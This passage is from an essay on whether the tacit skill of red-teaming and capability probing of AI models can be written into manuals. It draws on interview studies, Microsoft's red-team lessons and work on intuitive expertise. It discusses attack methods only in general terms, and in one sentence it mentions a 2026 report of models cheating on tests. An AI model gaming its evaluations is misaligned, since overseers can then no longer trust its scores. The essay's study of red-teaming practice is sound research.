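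A screenshot also leaves out much of what another tester needs. It shows a model's answer, but usually not whether it came on the second attempt or the two-hundredth, and people seldom post failed attempts. These omissions need not be deliberate. Most participants did this in their own time, largely for fun, and spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt, so careful records would have taken up a good part of that time.

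Professionals depended on the same scattered material. A member of one company's red team told the interviewers that the team had started with a methodical framework from academic research, designed for systems that output a number. When the team had to test systems that produced text, it went "back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for months. The company had people and money, so cost alone doesn't explain why it had no manual. The knowledge was new, and the people who had it were outside the company and hadn't organised it for others to use.

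The study can't show how much people were keeping secret. Inie and colleagues recruited mainly from those who discussed their work in public, and people with something to hide would have been less likely to post, agree to an interview or say everything they knew in one. Poor record-keeping was a more visible obstacle than secrecy among people who liked to share, but it may not have been a bigger one in the field as a whole.

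### What testers have published since

The researchers call their findings a snapshot of late 2022 and early 2023. Since then, organisations with paid staff have done much more of the writing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons and five case studies from the work of Microsoft's AI red team. The team, set up in 2018, carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024.

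It also provides the common vocabulary that the earlier red-teamers lacked. For each operation, the team records the system under test, the person whose behaviour the testers are imitating, the methods they used, the weakness that allowed the failure and the harm that could result. The imitated person can be an attacker or an ordinary user who sets off a failure by accident. Where possible, the team matches its methods to public catalogues kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. Two teams that filled in the same headings could compare their findings without working out what each other's terms meant.

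Some of the lessons cover things an expert might not think to mention. The team advises testers to start with the harm a product could cause and work backwards, rather than start with a favourite method of attack. It also tells them to check what the model can do. If a small model can't understand a certain kind of input, testing whether that input leads it astray will probably waste resources, and a beginner who doesn't know this could lose a week.

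One case study comes close to giving a recipe that another team could follow. To test whether an image generator reproduced stereotypes about men and women, the team wrote prompts about people at work without giving their sex, such as one about a secretary talking to a boss. It submitted each prompt 50 times and labelled the resulting pictures by hand. Another team would still have to decide which scenes to try and how to label a figure whose sex wasn't clear, but it would know how many pictures to generate and what to leave out of the prompt.

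Other parts were less complete. In January 2025 the team was still working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The guidelines were to include examples of acceptable and risky replies, which would put ostensive knowledge into writing. The team had also released PyRIT, a free software tool that lets other testers run many of the team's methods. But the team left open how organisations should standardise red-teaming, and warned that individual frameworks, presumably including its own, "are often overly restrictive".

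Five case studies are also a small sample of more than 80 operations. A company has ordinary reasons not to publish the rest, such as protecting its products and saving its staff's time. Unlike the hobbyists, Microsoft's red team has the means to keep good records, but outsiders can read only what the company chooses to release.

Evaluators who specialise in capability elicitation have also turned experienced people's habits into written instructions, in METR's 2024 guidelines, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 protocol, and the playbook and international best-practice document of 2026. METR's advice to look for a trivial cause behind a score of zero corrects a mismatched salience. Its suggestion that a second team should try to beat the result could help with unrecognised knowledge, because another team will have different habits. If the second team gets a much better score, both teams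 have a reason to find out which habit made the difference.

All these documents took staff time to write, and their writers had to know what to include. The documents do little about secrecy. A government institute can publish its own methods, but a better guide wouldn't let it release a company's private test questions.

### Why there is always more to write

Even a laboratory with no secrets and an excellent writer would probably never finish its manual. Collins and Thorne (2026) explain why in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. A new practice first appears in a small group, often before its members understand why it works. Outsiders learn about it in conversation. Later somebody explains it in writing, and eventually it may become standard textbook material. By then, other people have introduced new practices that nobody has written about yet.

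People can make relational knowledge explicit, but Collins and Thorne add that new relational knowledge is bound to appear as a science advances. They think people can easily mistake steady progress in writing down old practices for progress towards a complete written science. A science could get close to that only if it stopped changing much. The closest example they give is molecular biology, where they say researchers agree so thoroughly on methods by the end of a PhD that the remaining work resembles solving many set puzzles.

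Collins and Thorne base this on long studies of physicists and other scientists, and offer it as a sketch rather than a measurement. It seems likely to apply even more strongly to probing. Short leads are as good for a TEA laser today as in 1971, so a physicist had to learn about them only once. But a prober's subject changes whenever a company releases or updates a model. Some of what she knows about the old version may no longer be true, and she has to find out how the new one behaves.

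A simple model shows how much this matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Think of a team's know-how as a collection of separate items, such as a useful setting, a warning or a prompt that works. Each month *a* new items arrive, all unwritten. The team writes up a fraction *w* of its unwritten items, and a fraction *d* of all items, written or not, goes out of date. If *U* is the number of unwritten items and *W* the number of written ones that are still valid, then each month:

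change in *U* = *a* − *wU* − *dU*

change in *W* = *wU* − *dW*

The numbers stop changing when each line equals zero, which gives:

*U* = *a* / (*w* + *d*)

*W* = *wU* / *d*

written share = *W* / (*U* + *W*) = *w* / (*w* + *d*)

Suppose that each month the team learns ten new items and writes up a sixth of its unwritten ones. If a third of all items go out of date each month, an item lasts three months on average. The team ends up with 20 unwritten items and 10 written ones, so its manual contains a third of its valid knowledge. If only one item in 24 goes out of date each month, an item lasts two years on average. The team then ends up with 48 unwritten items and 192 written ones, so the manual contains 80%.

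The team with the better manual also has more than twice as many unwritten items, so a newcomer there could learn a larger share of the job by reading but would still have more to learn from her colleagues. The number of new items each month doesn't affect the written share, as long as the team keeps writing up the same fraction. If items last only three months, doubling that fraction would raise the written share only from a third to a half.

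This version of the model assumes that writing something down doesn't affect how long it stays true, which is doubtful for red-teaming. Inie and colleagues say that many of the techniques in their study had stopped working on the most popular models, partly because red-teamers shared them so openly, which let developers fix the weaknesses. Suppose unwritten items last two years, but only three months once the team publishes them. The manual is then back to a third, even though the team writes as diligently as before. Red-teamers might be pleased, since getting weaknesses fixed is one of their aims, but it would be harder for an examiner to build a large and lasting syllabus.

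The model also assumes that the team writes up a sixth of the unwritten items each month, however many there are. That means eight write-ups a month when items last two years, compared with three and a third when they last three months. If items last two years but the team never has time for more than three and a third write-ups a month, it ends up with 160 unwritten items and 80 written ones. The written share is again a third, because it now depends only on the ratio of monthly write-ups to monthly arrivals.

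| Assumption | Unwritten items | Written items | Written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items last three months on average | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Items last two years | 48 | 192 | 80% |
| Items last two years unwritten, three months once published | 48 | 24 | 33% |
| Items last two years, but the team can write up only 3⅓ a month | 160 | 80 | 33% |

Long-lasting knowledge therefore makes a good manual possible, but someone also has to keep writing it, and publication mustn't make its contents outdated too quickly. Neither Microsoft's red team nor the interviewers measured these rates, so we can't tell from the table how much real probing know-how anyone has written down. The table also includes only know-how that somebody could write down. If some of the skill is somatic or collective, the manual would cover a smaller share of the whole.

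### Do strategies last longer than prompts?

Someone writing a manual could reply that it could teach the general strategies behind prompts, which change more slowly, instead of collecting the prompts themselves. Inie and colleagues write that "techniques often become outdated sooner than strategies". They also say that the great majority of the categories in other researchers' later catalogues overlap with their own. This overlap is only mild support, because broad categories are easy to match and a strategy can remain on a list long after it has stopped being much use.

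Microsoft's experience is a better test. One of the 28 interviewees said another red-teamer had noticed that the usual form of a well-known attack didn't seem to work on one company's model. He wondered whether that kind of attack had worked only from early to late 2022. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft reported using a variant of it in several operations. The general idea was still useful about two years later, even though the familiar wording had apparently failed on at least one model.

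In another of their case studies, the team found that an AI product for processing video had an outdated component with a well-known type of security flaw. A tester with ordinary security training would have known to look for it, without any special knowledge of language models. The author of a manual can therefore borrow a good deal of durable advice from older fields.

Collins and Thorne give a more recent example, which involves no attack. In the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. The contestant can then keep her door or switch to the remaining one. Switching doubles her chance of winning, which surprises most people, and there are many explanations of it online. In 2023 ChatGPT failed on a changed version, the "Dumb Monty Hall problem", which Colin Fraser had written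 about. About a year later, language models were getting it right.

Collins and Thorne then invented another version, and a panel of models answered it very differently from a panel of people. Collins and Thorne expect models to catch up on this version too. So Fraser's prompt exposed the weakness for about a year, but the strategy of changing a famous puzzle kept working, though it may not work indefinitely. The evidence is limited to two versions of one puzzle. Collins and Thorne were also writing in 2025, and a later model might cope with any version a prober could think of.

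They argue that the models improved because people had written about the changed puzzle or developers had stepped in, not because the models had become better at reasoning. That claim is contentious, and their example doesn't settle it. Either way, the prompt stopped being useful. But if they are right about even some cases, publishing a good test question helps make it obsolete, and the company with 200 secret puzzles is sensible to keep them secret.

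So the reply seems right that strategies last longer than prompts, but advice often lasts because it is general. "Begin with the harm the product could cause" will probably still be good advice in ten years. A newcomer who reads it still has to work out which harms are likely in a homework helper, how to test for them and whether a worrying response is serious. For that she needs more specific information about the current model, which is the part of the manual most likely to be out of date.

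The set of strategies isn't fixed either. In 2025 Microsoft's team listed among its open questions how testers should probe for abilities such as persuasion and deception, and what risks video generators might bring. The cheating that the UK institute reported in 2026 gives testers another thing to look for. A red-teamer could have learned many ways to make a chatbot misbehave from the 2023 catalogue, but not to check whether a model had cheated on a test.

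## Is part of probing skill a trained habit that instructions cannot give?

Suppose a newcomer had an up-to-date manual of every setting, warning and strategy her colleagues could think of. She might still spend a week on a transcript that one of them reads in an afternoon, and miss the line that mattered. Collins would call the knowledge she lacks somatic if it depends on her colleague's trained body and brain. But probers read and type at a desk, so it isn't obvious what could be bodily about their skill.

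### Can desk work be somatic?

On a narrow reading, somatic knowledge is skill at moving the body. Popular summaries encourage this reading, such as the one on the website Commoncog, which gives a tennis backhand, playing the guitar and riding a bicycle as examples. Almost none of a prober's skill is somatic in this sense, because typing is nearly the only bodily skill she uses, and she could dictate her prompts and probe just as well.

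A wider reading includes any response that practice has trained into one person's brain, whether or not it moves a muscle. Receiving Morse code, for example, doesn't take a trained hand as sending it does, but a learner who has memorised the complete table of dots and dashes still can't follow a message at normal speed. She has to practise until she hears letters without counting dots.

Collins's wording allows the wider reading. In a passage that Thornton quotes in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Collins compares people, "per individual body and brain", with cats, dogs, trees and sieves, because much of what people do works as a mechanism too. He also attributes the limits on human typing to people rather than to the task. Neither remark is limited to skills that use muscles, so both would fit a Morse operator who has learned to hear letters.

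However, Collins's comparison with cats and sieves excludes how people choose one action over another. Noticing an odd line in a transcript could therefore be somatic, while deciding whether to report it probably isn't. He also counts language as collective knowledge, so even the quickest reader of transcripts relies on knowledge she shares with other people.

### What practice might train

Fast reading is the most plausible candidate. For example, a model might fill 300 pages planning a rail trip across Europe and, on page 40, copy a Sunday timetable into the plan for a Monday. Every later connection depends on that mistake. A beginner reads each page with equal care and is tired by page 60, while an experienced prober skims, slows down at page 40 and turns back. She may feel that something is wrong with the page before she can say what.

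She may also sense that a model is close to a different answer. Suppose she asks which of twelve recipes would suit a guest who can't eat nuts or milk. One model's answer is wrong but tentative, and it mentions the right recipe in passing. She suspects that a small change to the set-up would produce the right answer, so she tries one. Another model gives the same wrong answer, and she moves on. If her sense is real, it probably comes from hundreds of earlier answers, most of which she has forgotten.

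Knowing when to change methods is harder to classify. After rewording a question five times, a prober has to decide whether to try a sixth wording or give the model a calculator. Collins would keep this decision out of the somatic category because it is a choice. But a feeling that rewording has stopped helping may come first, and practice could have trained that feeling.

### How the work feels

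The red-teamers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed describe something like a trained habit. One said he had "a fair amount of intuition" about what a model could do, and that much of the work was "being able to make snap judgments" about what would succeed. Another described "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two, on a question he hadn't really meant to explore.

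Inie and colleagues connect this with "reflection-in-action", Donald Schön's term for how professionals work out an approach to an unfamiliar case while handling it. Each attempt both explores the case and tests a guess. Most of the red-teamers planned this way as they worked. A manual could describe the practice, but it couldn't list the moves in advance, because each one depends on the model's last answer.

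The participants also described probing in physical terms, such as pushing a model into a corner, bending it or getting it to fall over. One compared the work to hacking at something with a machete. This language doesn't show that the skill is physical, because people also use physical terms for work that isn't, such as pushing a bill through parliament.

All of this is evidence about how probing feels. The interviewers didn't check whether the man with the snap judgements was right more often than chance, and a gambler at a slot machine could report the same trance. A study by Yu and colleagues, which Inie and colleagues summarise, comes a little closer to a test. Among its 92 participants, those who rated their own knowledge more highly tended to succeed more often. But people without special training also succeeded, and those who rated their knowledge highly could have gained it by reading.

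### When does a hunch deserve trust?

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein give a way to judge such claims in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition worked, and Kahneman had spent much of his showing how intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

Both accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. Klein and his colleagues had found this among commanders of firefighting companies. A commander usually thought of only one plan, ran through it in his head and changed it if he saw a flaw. He could skip the alternatives because he had more than ten years of real and imagined fires to draw on. If the red-teamer's snap judgements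 are genuine, they probably work in much the same way.

Recognition of this kind requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable signs and a proper chance to learn them, which includes finding out when one was wrong. Kahneman and Klein add that confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition is met. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. The feeling persisted even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

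Probing only partly meets the first condition. A prober can still develop skill when a model's answers to the same question vary between runs, just as poker players develop skill with random cards because the odds stay the same. But a company can change how a model tends to respond with an update. Chess masters need about 10,000 hours of practice, with pieces that always move the same way. Most skills take far less, but if a prober's model changes every few months, some of the signs may change before she has finished learning them.

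The second condition is more troublesome because she gets feedback on only some of her mistakes. She sees at once that her approach worked when a homework helper gives away a full answer, but if she decides that a model can't do something and stops, she gets no sign that it could have.

Suppose she sorts 100 failed tasks into 50 where the model seems close and 50 that look hopeless, then works on the first 50 and gets the model to succeed on 30. That 60% success rate would feel like good instinct even if the same effort would have produced 30 successes among the hopeless tasks. In that case, her sorting was no better than a coin toss, and she has missed 30 tasks the model can do. To find out, she could pick ten of the hopeless tasks at random and work just as hard on those. One success would suggest that her instinct is useful, while six would suggest that it isn't. Ten is a small sample,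 but without it she has no evidence about the tasks she gave up on.

A hunch can also cause the outcome it predicts. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself. Similarly, a prober who thinks a model is weak may give it fewer attempts and worse tools. The model then scores badly, and she trusts her judgement a little more next time.

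Some interviewees got better feedback by writing the model's background instructions themselves, so that they could tell whether it had broken them. This helps with testing for broken rules, because the tester can decide in advance what counts as a failure. It is harder to do for abilities, since nobody has a complete list of what a model can do.

Inie and colleagues call red-teaming tasks "wicked problems", which means, among other things, that they have no clear stopping point and no complete list of possible solutions. They regard intuition and experience as essential for such problems. Kahneman and Klein would probably disagree. Both may be essential in the sense that a red-teamer has nothing better to go on, but the lack of a rule doesn't make a hunch accurate. If a task gives no reliable signs, or no feedback on mistakes, a veteran's hunch may be no better than a beginner's.

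A prober's intuition is therefore best assessed separately for each kind of judgment. Kahneman and Klein say that experts are usually skilled at some tasks in their field and not at others. They give the example of auditors, who may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A prober might reliably notice when a tool has cut off a model's instructions, because she can repair the fault, run the test again and see within minutes whether she was right. Her sense that a model has reached its limit deserves much less trust, even if it feels the same to her.

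### Getting experts' habits into words

The simplest way to find out what an expert is responding to is to have her think aloud while she works, as Inie and colleagues did. This records the thoughts she has in words. It may miss a habit that works without her attention, and talking may disrupt that habit, as watching the keys slows a typist down.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods designed for habits of this kind. Because the expert may not be able to explain her judgement correctly, the interviewer asks her about particular incidents and infers from the details what she was responding to. If the expert is a prober, he might open an old transcript and ask where she first became suspicious, what was on the page at that moment and what would have reassured her.

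Kahneman and Klein's best example is Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's study of neonatal intensive care nurses. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how they knew. By asking about specific cases, the researchers identified a range of signs, some of which weren't yet in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Crandall and Gamblian later confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme, which spread widely.

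The nurses' task resembles reading a transcript, since both involve picking out faint signs of something hidden. But a later blood test showed whether the nurses were right. A prober who suspects that a model has an undiscovered ability has no equivalent test, so an interviewer who carefully recorded the signs she relies on might be recording signs that don't indicate any ability.

Having a questioner at all may matter. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) compared 20 pieces of reasoning about fiction that an expert wrote alone with 20 drawn from his conversations with a questioner. Three language models rated the pieces without being told which were which. The pieces from conversations averaged 4.80 for how natural the reasoning was, and the solo pieces averaged 1.30. The solo pieces contained more information for their length, and the difference in completeness was too small to rule out chance.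 This evidence is weak because Zou and Xu were the expert and the questioner, and no learner tried to use the results.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, worked from what experts did instead of interviewing them. They used real text conversations in which a child between first and fifth grade makes a maths mistake. Each conversation came with the original reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert who had seen the same mistake. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to extract how the expert teachers think. It produced an eight-step guide.

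Cho and colleagues compared this guide with one that other researchers had made by interviewing four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis. They also had GPT-4o write a guide without seeing any conversations, and another from the conversations but with only three steps, to match the interview guide. Then they recruited people online who had never tutored maths. Each person read one guide or none, saw three worked examples and wrote replies to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring they were, and the researchers calculated how far the average score fell below the experts' average.

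| Guide the novices received | Participants | Estimated points below experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| From interviews with expert tutors | 87 | 0.43 |
| From GPT-4o, without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| From GPT-4o, with conversations, three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| From GPT-4o, with conversations, no set number of steps | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices who spent a few minutes reading the eight-step guide scored about as well as the experts, and about half a point better than novices given the interview guide. This suggests that people who can't fully explain a skill may still leave enough evidence in their work for someone or something else to explain part of it.

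But the advantage over the interview guide came from the caring scores, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in usefulness. The second step of the new guide told novices to begin by acknowledging the child's effort. About 60% of their replies opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% among novices whose guide GPT-4o had written without conversations. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, using various guides. General tutoring tips from two university websites did roughly as well overall as the eight-step guide and at least as well on caring, though worse on usefulness. The novices never received those tips, so the comparison is indirect, but they may have gained mostly what they could have learned from a university website.

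The scoring is another reason for caution. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71), but less well on usefulness (0.54). A second model's scores gave similar results. The scores don't measure whether any child learned more maths. The method also needs a capable model. When Cho and colleagues repeated the test of written replies with a weaker one, Claude 3 Haiku, its own guides didn't help, and the interview guide worked better.

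Tutoring by text is closer to probing than nursing is, because the tutor has to work out from a few lines what has gone wrong and decide what to type next. A laboratory that saved its probers' sessions could try the same method. But Cho and colleagues showed the novices only the last four turns, with the mistake at the end, while a large part of a prober's work is finding the mistake among 300 pages. Cho and colleagues also had expert replies to compare with, whereas experienced probers might disagree about the best next move and have no way to settle it.

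### Is a complete description enough?

Cho and colleagues suspect that "acknowledge the student's effort" worked because it was concrete and easy to carry out. A novice can do it the first time she reads it, but she can understand and agree with "notice when the model has stopped making progress" and still not notice when it happens.

Kahneman and Klein give examples of this gap between following an explanation and having the skill. Chess players such as Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find alone, though those grandmasters could see that the idea was sound when someone led them through it. Similarly, few people can quickly think of a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. A trainee prober could agree with every note on an annotated transcript, then see nothing in a fresh one. The notes may be complete,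 but she still needs practice at finding such things without them.

Someone could object that these habits are relational knowledge that nobody has analysed yet, not somatic knowledge. The nurses are good evidence for this view, because they couldn't explain their skill until somebody asked in the right way, and then they could explain much of it. Collins says the three kinds of tacit knowledge feel alike to the person who has them. A prober who insists that she just sees it therefore hasn't shown that her knowledge is somatic, since she may only have lacked a good interviewer.

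Kahneman and Klein describe an older study that also supports the objection. In 1970 Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated their judgements from the test's 11 scales. On new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians because, unlike people, they applied the same weights every time. The clinicians hadn't stated these rules, but Goldberg could recover a useful version of them from their answers. A transcript isn't a set of scores, however, so someone or something has to read it before a formula can help.

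Collins's definitions also pose a problem for the objection. He thinks that people can in principle make somatic knowledge explicit too, so writing a habit down doesn't prove that it was relational. The question is whether a person can use the habit after reading about it. Kahneman and Klein don't report how well new nurses did after the training programme, or how much practice with real babies they also needed. Cho and colleagues gave their novices one practice question, and no group practised at length with corrections. A fair test with probers would give some trainees a full list of signs and others the same list plus weeks of corrected practice, then time both groups on new transcripts.

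The objection is probably right about many of the signs that probers use, and a patient interviewer could help them explain some of what they "just see". It is less convincing about speed. The Morse learner has the whole code in front of her but still can't follow the message. A trainee who knows every warning sign but has to check for them one at a time, page by page, is in much the same position.

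## What do only communities of practitioners know about probing?

Suppose a trainee has learned through practice to read transcripts as fast as her colleagues and notice what they notice. She immediately sees that a model planning a birthday party has invented a discount code for a bakery. She then has to decide whether to report the code, dismiss it as a harmless slip, or spend two days looking for other inventions. She can't decide this from her skill at reading transcripts alone, because the answer depends partly on what other probers currently accept.

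Collins calls this kind of knowledge collective. Unlike a trained habit, it can't be kept up by practising alone. If a prober leaves the field for five years but keeps practising on old transcripts, she will come back reading as fast as ever, but her sense of what belongs in a report will be out of date because other practitioners' standards will have changed.

### Where written rules run out

At least four of a prober's judgements seem to depend on current standards: what counts as harm, how much help a model may fairly have, how much effort makes a negative result credible, and which odd results are worth pursuing. An organisation could write a rule for each, but someone would still need judgement to apply it.

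Harm is the best-documented example. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse sets of test prompts for red-teaming. Two of them found it hard to judge whether a model violates copyright when it supplies the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song. Another, who was working abroad, struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. A rule that counts anything illegal as harmful would leave him to decide which country's law to use. If the rule named a country, he would still have to decide whether a model that explains the law on cannabis is helping someone to break it.

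*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, recounts a public failure of this type at Google in February 2024. The company's Gemini model produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. Most observers blamed a hidden technique that added words about diversity to people's prompts, so that pictures of chief executives, for example, wouldn't all show white men. Google admitted that Gemini had shown a range of people in "cases that should clearly not show a range". Almost anyone could see that these were such cases, but the rule made no exception for them. A list of exceptions would have to include popes, Victorian football teams and much else, and nobody could be sure it was complete.

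Deciding what help is fair raises a similar problem. Suppose a team is testing how good a model is at crosswords. Letting it use a dictionary seems fair, since many people use one, but telling it that clue 14 is an anagram seems unfair unless the newspaper prints that for everyone. A ban on "help that does part of the task" doesn't determine which help is fair, because people can disagree about what the task is. Their views also change. A calculator might once have looked like cheating, but under METR's guidelines, testers should give a model tools.

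A team could require 40 hours of work before anyone reports that a model can't do something. But one tester could spend all 40 hours rewording the same question, while another tried eight different approaches in ten hours. The team would have to ask for 40 hours of reasonable effort, which presumably means something like trying what other competent testers would have tried. The Glasgow physicists couldn't tell from the sapphire itself how many days were enough. They raised their standard of effort after watching Checkhov work.

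A model writing a soup recipe might put one sentence in Portuguese and then carry on in English. The sentence may be a meaningless slip or the first sign of a fault that will matter in other tasks. A tester who investigated everything unexpected would never finish. Instructing her to investigate only what was unexpected and important wouldn't help, because she would still have to judge whether the sentence was important.

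Collins and Thorne distinguish actions like a salute from actions like a greeting. A soldier can salute properly by making the same movement every time, but a person who greeted everyone identically, at parties and at funerals, would soon seem hostile or mad. Sending a fixed prompt to a model 50 times is like saluting, and a manual can teach it, but deciding which of the 50 replies are harmful is more like greeting people.

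An organisation can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a rule, much as governments choose speed limits. It could count a failure as real if it happens in three runs out of five, which anyone can check without special insight. But somebody still has to notice when the rule gives silly results, and they can't do that by applying the rule.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, report a real case of such a rule. They interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming or was close to it. One, an outside expert, tested a government-developed chatbot by trying to get it to reproduce any term from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. A list like this makes it quick to decide whether an answer fails, but it can miss a cruel answer that contains no listed word and reject a decent one that quotes a listed word to condemn it.

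### The paper nobody followed up

Collins has studied how physicists decide what to pursue. Collins and Thorne describe how, in 2014, he sent a paper to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists and asked whether they would follow it up. The paper attacked the orthodox way of detecting the waves, which compares beams of light travelling through vacuum pipes. Its author was a physics professor, and one of the group admitted that "this man knows how to write a scientific paper". But they recognised it as a fringe paper and chose not to study it further, as Collins had expected.

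He then asked them why. From their answers and his own knowledge of the field, he put together eight reasons:

- Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
- Something about the style was wrong, in ways that are hard to state.
- They had never heard of the journal.
- They had never heard of the author.
- They had never come across this article or a similar one by him.
- He had little record of scientific accomplishment.
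- The journal and the paper were "incestuous" in who wrote and who cited whom.
- It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and such attacks were past their sell-by date.

The reason about training is Collins's own, from his understanding of how science works. The physicists gave the other seven.

Collins and Thorne can imagine turning one of the eight, incestuous citation, into an index. Software could calculate what share of a paper's references are to the author's own work. But somebody would have to decide how high a share is too high, and they joke that their own article might fail because it cites Collins so often. A 20% limit might exclude a pioneer whose subject nobody else has studied, while a crank could get under a 60% limit by adding references to Newton. To choose a sensible limit, a physicist would already need a good idea of which papers deserve reading.

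They regard the remaining judgements as tacit. This seems a little strong for the author's record, because a database could count his publications, though the count wouldn't show whether they mattered. A database also couldn't easily replace "never heard of him", which is informative when it comes from someone who would have heard of anyone competent, but not from a first-year student.

The physicists also knew that their reasons could mislead them. One mentioned "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein". When Joe Weber, who had earned their respect, claimed that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed, physicists gave the idea some attention. Collins and Thorne argue that purely statistical tests of relevance would rule out all innovation, because a new idea has no track record.

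The study is limited because the group was small, Collins chose the paper, and the reasons people give for a quick decision may not be what produced it. The experts' agreement doesn't prove they were right either, although their decision seems to have done little harm, since detectors of the orthodox kind picked up gravitational waves in 2015. The study supports the narrower claim that these experts could agree about a paper whose faults didn't show in its presentation, and that they relied on knowledge of people, journals and old disputes that an outsider wouldn't have.

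### How far does the comparison with probing go?

Probers also have to decide which claims to ignore. Suppose a stranger posts online that a popular model can now write a workable railway timetable for a whole country, and a laboratory has to decide whether to spend a week testing this. An experienced prober might ask how many attempts the stranger made, whether any tester she trusts has seen the same thing, and whether similar claims have proved wrong before. She could combine her answers into a score, but she would still have to decide what score justifies a week's work.

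Probers can often check a claim faster than physicists can, which weakens the comparison between them. A prober may need only minutes to run the prompt herself, while a physicist might need days to find the error in a long argument. Shared judgement therefore matters less for a simple positive result than for a test that needs an expensive set-up or a report that a model can't do something.

The physicists had also had long, similar training, whereas more than half of the people whom Ren and colleagues interviewed had been red-teaming for less than a year. In such a young field, a prober can't conclude much from never having heard of somebody, and trying to might even do harm. The company red team in Inie and colleagues' study would have missed the people who knew most if it had ignored Twitter users without a record of accomplishment.

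A deeper difference is that judgements of harm depend on values. The physicists agreed on a claim about nature that an experiment could have disproved, but no such experiment can show that a community is wrong to call an answer harmful. Collins and Thorne put the science of Covid lockdowns in a separate group of sciences, where judgement always plays an unusually large part and varies with moral codes and social contexts. Decisions about harm probably belong in that group too, while the question of whether a model can repair a broken program is much closer to physics.

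### How red-teamers settle what counts as harm

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues looked for signs of a shared sense of harm among red-teamers by interviewing people who had published or worked with red-teaming datasets. They identified 107 suitable people from public sources, invited 76 and interviewed 22, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused other people's. The interviewers read each person's publications beforehand and asked about particular decisions, to make participants less likely to describe an idealised version of their work.

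Many participants had not defined harm for themselves. Those who reused a dataset adopted its categories and rarely challenged them, though some chose which of its prompts to use. One concentrated on prompts about illegal activity because he thought they mattered more than fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known dataset because its labels didn't match his understanding of copyright. A participant building a new dataset about social stigmas asked people for examples and read papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

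Each of these choices may have been sensible. But someone who downloads the finished dataset sees only the categories, and may quickly adopt them without knowing whether its makers argued about them for weeks or never discussed them. If fifty laboratories then use the same categories, they will appear to have agreed on a standard when they may only have copied it.

The sample is mostly academic. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, all had a background in computer science, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. Company red teams may have more settled habits, but Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, doubt that these teams have settled them well. They say that red-teamers had to develop "homegrown taxonomies of harms" while design teams were still wondering what to look for. All four work at Microsoft Research,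 but they describe their article as an essay that uses no internal company information and isn't based on a particular empirical study.

The argument rests on a comparison with social media. Platforms at first relied on employees' gut feelings about what to remove, under a rule of "Feel bad? Take it down". Companies that did this often underestimated the harm that women and minorities faced, because their engineers were unlike most of their users. If the comparison holds, a red team could agree on nearly every case and still be wrong about many, since people with similar lives tend to overlook the same things. The comparison can't show how often this happens in red-teaming.

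For this reason, some practitioners want far more people to take part. Singh and colleagues, from the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, did 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events. The alliance had helped to host one of these, a large event at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, so the researchers weren't entirely detached. They describe the lack of expert consensus as a defining feature of the field's debates. One practitioner traced the uncertainty to "what we desire to begin with". Another, who had helped to organise a public competition, said a broad range of people had to keep redefining safety.

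This fits poorly with Collins and Thorne's picture of science, in which experts protect their discussions by controlling who joins them, because the people who know most about a harm may be outside the group. A teacher can judge better than a security engineer whether a homework helper's explanation will mislead a nine-year-old. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' participants pointed out that praising someone's question sounds normal in English but strange in Korean, which a tester wouldn't learn from other testers unless one of them spoke Korean. So a red-teamer may need to belong to two communities, or work closely with someone from the second. None of the 22 participants had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red-teaming.

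### What counts as success, and who decides

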